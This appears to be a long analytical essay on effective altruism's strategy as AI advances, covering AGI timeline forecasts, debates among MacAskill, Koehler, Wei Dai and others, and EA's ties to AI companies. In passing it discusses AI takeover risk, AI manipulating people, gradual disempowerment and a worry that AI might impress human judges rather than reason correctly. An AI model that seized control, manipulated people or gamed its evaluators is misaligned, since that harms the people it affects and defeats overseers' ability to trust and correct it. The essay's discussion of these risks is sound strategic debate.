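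These replies work well against the claim that other work is useless. But as a reader pointed out in the comments, the main reason for favouring AI is that it may be much more important, and the team had deliberately left that comparison aside. Suppose a grant to an animal charity would do 10 units of good without transformative AI but only 4 with it. A funder who could get 8 units from AI safety should choose that instead, but if the AI project would do only 3, the animal charity would still be the better choice. Funders have to estimate both numbers, which they can't do just by knowing when AGI will arrive.

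The comparison also depends on values, so people who agree on when AGI will arrive could still rank the causes differently. Groff argued that putting existential risk above animal welfare and global health seems to require longtermism, possibly in a form that lets tiny chances of enormous benefits dominate every decision. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough that the case didn't rely on tiny probabilities, though it might require caring somewhat about future people. A supporter of pausing AI thought that buying time could save lives very cheaply, even counting only people alive today.

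A large risk also doesn't guarantee that sending more people to work on it will help. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies, which then used them to look responsible while racing ahead. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about making AGI safe and more pessimistic about stopping it, but agreed that working out how to pause fit within the new strategy. If Miller is right, 80,000 Hours should turn to AI but nearly reverse some of its earlier advice.

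In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), Tobias Häberli rejected the choice between AI safety and everything else. He argued that people in every cause should assume that AI will probably reshape the world over the next 10–15 years and choose their work accordingly. An animal charity might then put less into a campaign that needs thirty years and more into rules for AI-run farms. This is the best advice in the debate for people outside AI safety, because it accounts for short timelines without assuming that only one field can respond to them. But it leaves out the option of moving to AI safety, which for some of those people will be better than adapting their current work.

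### How soon?

Sceptics found weaknesses in the original case for AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours had cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. David Mathers objected that an AI could meet the forecast's definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and being mistaken for a human. None of this would show that it could learn a new job as quickly as a person or keep working sensibly for weeks. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

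Another commenter preferred a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which seemed to make drastic near-term change unlikely. Fenwick replied that the tournament dated from 2022. In March of that year the Metaculus forecast was about 2057, and by the time of the announcement it was 2030. The Rethink Priorities team warned that a technology can be as powerful as expected and still change society more slowly, or differently. For example, Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, nuclear weapons would lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century.

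The doubts about technical progress now look mistaken. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his predictions and found that most of his errors were underestimates. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by that September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important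 open problems.

The sceptics were more accurate about the economy. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. This fits Russell's mistake and matters for Häberli's question, because charities work in the wider world, not in AI laboratories.

Forecasts shortened again that autumn. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

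Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company. Under the group's own model, acceleration this large had less than a 4% chance, and the group could not firmly explain why the model had been wrong. But most of the simpler methods it tried also pointed to 2027, and the slowest to mid-2028. AGI by 2030 now looks like a cautious assumption, whereas 80,000 Hours had to defend it as merely plausible in 2025.

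### What follows for CEA

Shorter timelines make it more urgent to do whatever will help with AI, and they make plans that take many years to produce results look worse. But they also weaken the case for everyone recruiting for AI. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, a student who starts considering AI safety in 2026 will have little time to train, find a job and accomplish something, whether they come through EA or a course on AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was urgent to pause or slow the development of frontier AI. Doing that depends more on governments, companies and people who already have influence than on new graduates.

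General recruitment is at the greatest disadvantage when AGI is a few years away. Suppose it takes two years for someone to go from an AI course to useful work, and four years for someone who first has to learn about EA and compare causes. If AGI arrives in one year, both are too late. If it arrives in three, only the AI course is fast enough. If it arrives in fifteen, the extra two years matter little and the broader education may be worth having. CEA would need real figures like these to know how much its method delays useful work, and it has not published any.

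Organisations also shouldn't plan only for the earliest date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares how much good extra effort would do under short and long timelines. If companies automate AI research very soon, governments will have had little time to prepare, and the AI safety community probably won't manage to spend most of its money effectively before then. People who prepare for the mid-2030s could therefore do as much good as those who prepare for 2027, even if they think the later date is less likely.

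This leaves open whether CEA in particular should change. The decision by 80,000 Hours made general community building more neglected, and in its announcement 80,000 Hours said it was glad that CEA and other organisations were filling that role. If CEA left too, the movement would lose much of the general community building that remained. On the other hand, most of the benefits of that work could come too late. CEA's programmes differ a good deal in how soon they have effects. An experienced official can meet an AI researcher during a weekend at EA Global, while an introductory course may take years to affect anybody's work. So even someone who expects AGI very soon has a reason to rebalance CEA's programmes before asking it to give up its mission.

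## Can EA keep its principles and make the AI transition a central mission?

In October 2025, William MacAskill argued on the EA Forum that EA could keep its principles and make the AI transition a central mission. He wanted EA's identity to include working towards a good transition to a world with AGI, while it carried on with global health, factory farming, pandemics and AI safety. More people would work on post-AGI preparedness, which covers problems that advanced AI will raise even if it never escapes human control, such as who gets to command it.

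MacAskill was responding to two attitudes he had seen in and around EA. Some people thought EA had done its job by noticing AI about ten years before everyone else and could now fade away. Another Forum post, *the soul of ea is in trouble*, describes the same trend: people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. MacAskill thought it would be a great loss if EA became little more than a way into AI safety, or a movement with a few fixed causes.

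### The proposed mission

MacAskill offered his list of neglected areas as an illustration, in no order of priority. It covered:

- AI systems themselves: what character developers should give them, how to treat them if they have welfare, and what economic and political rights they should have.
- Power: coups by people who control advanced AI, the survival of democracy, and "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence little by little as AI takes over their roles.
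- Reasoning: AI that manipulates people, and AI that helps them think and coordinate.
- The long run: who governs space, how to avoid suffering on an enormous scale, and research on overall strategy.

He also suggested some rough proportions. At least 30% of what EA courses teach might cover causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health. About half of EA's online debate might be about the transition to AGI, partly because those ideas are fresher. Perhaps 15% of people would work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and at least half might consider moving to them later.

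These figures don't show which existing work should shrink. But MacAskill thought an extra person in one of the newer areas was generally worth more than an extra person in AI safety, so AI safety would probably lose more potential recruits than global health would. AI safety could withstand the loss more easily because it already had ways to attract and train people. It had fellowships such as MATS, which trains researchers, and he estimated that a technical researcher at some employers could start on around $1 million a year, including shares. Many of the newer areas had almost no way for people to enter them.

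These fields also had few organisations that could hire anyone. MacAskill compared their state to where work on AI takeover was around 2014, and expected most interested people to follow other careers first and switch later. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy invited applications for projects to build up the fields, and wrote that the team was open to more applications than it received. This suggests that people with workable projects were at least as scarce as money.

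### Can "principles-first" be an excuse?

MacAskill strongly supports principles-first EA, but he worries that people can use the phrase as an excuse to keep promoting the same causes, when following the principles should mean changing direction as the world changes. CEA can't answer this concern by pointing to its emphasis on AI safety, because AI safety was already one of those causes.

MacAskill compared EA with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups in any sector if it expects them to make enough money. Yet he put the recent share of AI companies at something like 90%. (The only primary source he could find gave "over 50%" for the winter 2024 intake.) So an organisation can be neutral and still concentrate on AI. But Y Combinator can correct a bias towards a fashionable sector, because it eventually learns which of its companies made money. EA may never learn whether a year spent on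 AI rights did more good than a year spent on malaria.

One commenter asked for a prominent example of principles-first EA being used as cover. MacAskill based this worry on conversations and online discussion and named no organisation, so it is a warning rather than a finding about CEA.

He disagreed with CEA more directly over growth, which it had made its main aim. He thought extra effort would now do more good if it went into improving EA's culture, and explained why with a formula from economics:

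V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good EA does, K is its money, L is its people's work, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters relative to work. Suppose EA has enough money and people to do 100 units of good. Improving A by 10% adds 10 units. If money and people both double, the same improvement adds 20, while one more recruit with matching funds adds no more than before. MacAskill expected EA's money and people to grow a lot, partly because hundreds of people whose wealth came from AI would soon have billions of dollars to donate.

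The formula leaves out what it takes to raise A. MacAskill also thought culture was poorly suited to metrics, which makes it hard to tell whether an attempt to improve it has worked. His practical suggestions were fairly modest. He wanted experienced people to post on the Forum and attend conferences more, and courses to cover the newer areas. He also wanted EA to stop worrying so much about its brand, a habit he thought had taken hold after FTX and had failed even as public relations.

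### Why use EA for this?

A month earlier, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours had published a related argument, which she wrote for the same gathering of EA leaders where MacAskill first presented his. Her organization had already shifted its focus to AI, but she argued that it should still teach EA ideas and encourage people to join the community because this would help AI go well.

Koehler thought nobody yet had a proven method to scale up with more people and money. She compared the field to a start-up still testing widgets rather than a factory producing them. For example, people had only recently begun to worry about AI-enabled power grabs, and researchers were still working out what the problem was. The field therefore needed people who could keep rethinking their plans, she argued. It also needed people who reasoned explicitly about right and wrong, because common sense gives little guidance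 on AI rights, and money and prestige would tempt people in other directions.

She thought EA was at least fairly good at producing such people, though it had also produced Bankman-Fried. The rationality community cared more about reasoning well than about doing good, and the professional AI safety field tended to avoid explicit moral argument. A new movement might suit the purpose better, but it would take time to build and would probably fail.

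One reader of her memo doubted that EA materials taught people much, and believed they mainly attracted people who already thought in roughly this way and brought them together. If so, the community could still be very useful for AI, but MacAskill's 30% of the curriculum would matter less than whom the courses attracted and whom those people met.

### The student who arrives too late

MacAskill's impression was that AI safety groups were replacing EA groups on university campuses, and he thought this was probably a mistake, at least in extent. Suppose a 20-year-old student joins a group in 2025 and needs three years to start contributing to AI safety. The student would have four years of useful work if AGI arrives in 2032, but none if it arrives in 2027, the scenario in which the world would most need more safety researchers. MacAskill argued that several of his other areas would still matter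 after it was too late to influence whether AI is under control, and would matter more if progress was slow. Students also have time to think hard about strange ideas.

The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety was booming, and that a campus needed an AI safety group, not just an EA group, to take advantage of this. He found this strong enough to vary his advice by campus. Where possible, he wanted a campus to have both groups, with shared events, and he wanted AI safety groups to cover more of the newer areas.

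One commenter's experience supports both sides. They found the AI safety group at their university more exciting than the EA group and more serious about acting on ideas, but people with EA values led the AI safety group, at least at first.

The shorter forecasts of late 2026 strengthen the first half of MacAskill's argument. But a student who wants to work on AI rights or coups faces the same delay. MacAskill's alternative is better only if people can still influence those questions several years after AI safety's most important period has passed.

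### What if AI takeover is very likely?

Someone who expects AI to seize power may think that only preventing this matters. In response, MacAskill calculated the expected value of the future assuming a 90% risk of takeover. He counted a future after takeover as worth nothing and supposed that other failures would destroy half the future's value even without a takeover. The expected value is then 10% × 50%, or 5% of the value of the best possible future. Removing the takeover risk raises it to 50%. Halving both the takeover risk and the loss from other failures raises it to 55% × 75%, or about 41%.

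The table includes some combinations that MacAskill did not work out, and repeats the calculation for a reader who puts the risk of takeover at 10%.

| What people achieve | Expected value at 90% takeover risk | Expected value at 10% takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5% | 45% |
| Remove takeover risk | 50% | 50% |
| Halve takeover risk only | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Halve other losses only | 7.5% | 67.5% |
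| Halve both | 41.25% | 71.25% |

MacAskill still favoured a mixture at a 90% risk of takeover, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't account for how hard it is to make progress on either problem. At 90%, halving the takeover risk alone gains 22.5 points, nine times as much as halving the other losses alone. Preventing takeover should therefore come first, unless progress on the other problems is far easier, which it might be if almost nobody has tried. At 10%, the other problems clearly come first. MacAskill acknowledged that he was unusually interested in them, but said that several people with much higher estimates of takeover risk agreed, to varying degrees, that they were important.

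RobertM, who worked at Lightcone, raised an objection that does not depend on the 90% figure. RobertM thought superintelligence would almost certainly take the future out of human hands, for good or ill, so preserving democracy or shaping AI's character would matter only if it helped produce a friendly superintelligence. RobertM also thought the world was unlikely to lose between 10% and 90% of its potential value, which would leave little value for work in most of MacAskill's areas to save. Another commenter replied that work on democracy, persuasion and coups could help people get through the period of rapid AI progress, and might do more good than extra work on controlling AI. This reply depends on institutions still making important decisions during that period, and the faster AI improves, the less time they will have to make them.

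### Can anyone make progress?

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI and philosophy, doubted that people could solve these problems without pausing AI development, perhaps for decades. Understanding AI welfare might require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion might require knowing what good philosophical reasoning is. Wei Dai feared that a new movement would become attached to its own supposed solutions and then resist a pause.

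MacAskill replied that he favoured slowing down, including a pause once AI reached human level, but that people should ask how much they could improve the odds, even if they could not fully solve a problem. He assumed that the benefit of extra time grows at most logarithmically. If growth is logarithmic, each doubling of the time adds the same benefit, so stretching the period of rapid progress from six months to a year gains as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier.

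Wei Dai thought that longer pauses could be worth more than this if humanity had to solve several problems, and suggested comparing two curves:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) and f(x)^4

Suppose the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after a ten-year pause and 87.5% after a twenty-year pause. The second decade then helps half as much as the first. But if humanity must solve four such problems, and they are independent, the chance of solving all four rises from about 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. MacAskill's case for small gains is therefore weaker if failure on any one problem would ruin the future. He also hoped that AI could do some of the research, but Wei Dai warned that it might be easier for AI to impress human judges than to get the philosophy right.

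Even without this difficulty, newcomers might do harm. The commenter who had praised the AI safety group thought these fields had so few mentors and so little feedback that early entrants could easily achieve nothing or set a bad direction, and that a wise person might do more good in AI safety. The commenter also suspected that people in EA overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, but could accept people moving into the newer areas after three or four years. MacAskill had proposed much the same for most people.

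Another commenter, who worked on some of these topics, worried that EA's habit of judging actions by their consequences for individuals might miss how AI could change cultures or shift power from individuals to larger systems. The commenter would probably not press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism. MacAskill, answering a similar worry from Wei Dai, said EA should not be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He pointed out that people from EA and the rationality community had done nearly all the early work on AI alignment. Someone else objected that AI ethicists outside EA had been studying some of these issues, such as AI and democracy, for years. If so, EA should recruit some of them or learn from them before training its own students.

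### Would it still be EA?

Nick Laing, who had criticised 80,000 Hours' announcement, argued that a movement can succeed without a constant supply of new ideas. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and EA-linked charities and campaigns were growing. Laing warned against moving people too quickly out of causes where they had built skills. MacAskill welcomed the achievements but replied that the question for EA is whether people are doing the most good, and that AI could change the world so much that the current priorities would almost certainly be wrong. He gave environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as an example of a movement getting stuck.

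Both are right about different people. An experienced malaria researcher might lose more by switching than a first-year student would. Another commenter thought that if EA might now have ten or twenty good causes instead of five, it should put more effort into comparing them before sending people into all of them. That approach is closer to the principles Robinson set out than a fixed quota would be.

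Rose worried that readers would conclude that EA should be "all about AGI". Rose thought EA should be for anyone who cares deeply about doing good and accepts the principles, with the facts open to debate, and MacAskill strongly agreed. Another supporter of the post would still worry if more than 50–60% of EA discussion were about AI.

Claire Zabel, whose 2022 proposal had favoured recruiting through existential risk, now agreed with MacAskill that the move away from EA had gone too far. But she corrected his impression that EA's leading thinkers had abandoned it. She said most of them still held its values and had only concluded that promoting EA was not the best way to act on them. MacAskill welcomed the clarification.

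### A revival, and the people it might miss

The Forum's events organiser responded to MacAskill's post by asking how the site could host more discussion of governing a world with AGI, and liked the idea of having research fellows post their findings there. In 2026 Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, started a project to revive in-person EA communities. Reardon thought EA had retreated into professional AI safety after FTX collapsed, and that many of the most impressive people in AI safety had first learned to reason about doing good in general.

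The replies show how hard that will be. One commenter doubted that a movement could both value its methods above its conclusions and treat AI safety as the settled answer. The commenter wrote that Forethought, where MacAskill works, once funded doctoral students from many fields to study how to do the most good, but now concentrated on superintelligence. The commenter also wrote that people outside AI safety got less out of EA conferences than they had in 2022, although they were best placed to help EA change course.

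The commenter also complained that funding for other causes had dried up. Someone pointed out in reply that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had added $175 million to an existing $100 million for GiveWell in 2026. The commenter admitted exaggerating somewhat but maintained that the experience of taking part had changed. More money for malaria charities doesn't address that complaint, because a global health researcher may still find no one useful to talk to at a conference.

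Olvera observed in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (October 2026) that AI safety was becoming a separate movement. Because AI safety depends less on EA, EA can more easily recruit for MacAskill's newer areas. eNCA reported that at EA Global in New York that month, the geneticist Nadav Brandes recalled finding EA's interest in AI off-putting at first but later deciding that it had been right.

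### Is EA too close to AI companies?

MacAskill expected much of EA's new money to come from people who had grown rich through AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (November 2026) argued that EA was too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and called for humanists to take the lead.

EA has ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in EA, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to eNCA. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from EA's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. AI character is one of the areas on MacAskill's list. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complained that Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made billionaires and multimillionaires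 of many employees who belonged to EA or sympathised with it.

A critic on the EA Forum explained how this could corrupt EA's judgement. EA encouraged people to work on AI safety. Some joined AI companies, became rich, and now donate to EA organisations, including ones that evaluate those companies. Even if everyone involved is honest, an evaluator might hesitate to publish something that would cost its donors a lot of money.

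The claim about handing over the future is harder to assess. In December, Williams (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control is mainstream within EA, and cited Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. The AI safety community overlaps with EA but is a different group. MacAskill's list includes democracy and the gradual loss of human power as well as AI rights, so his proposal does not require people to want a handover.

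Conflicts of interest could still affect which of his areas get attention. People who want to influence an AI's character may do it best inside the company that trains it, but people who study how a company could use AI to seize power need to be free to name that company and should not depend on its shareholders for their salaries.
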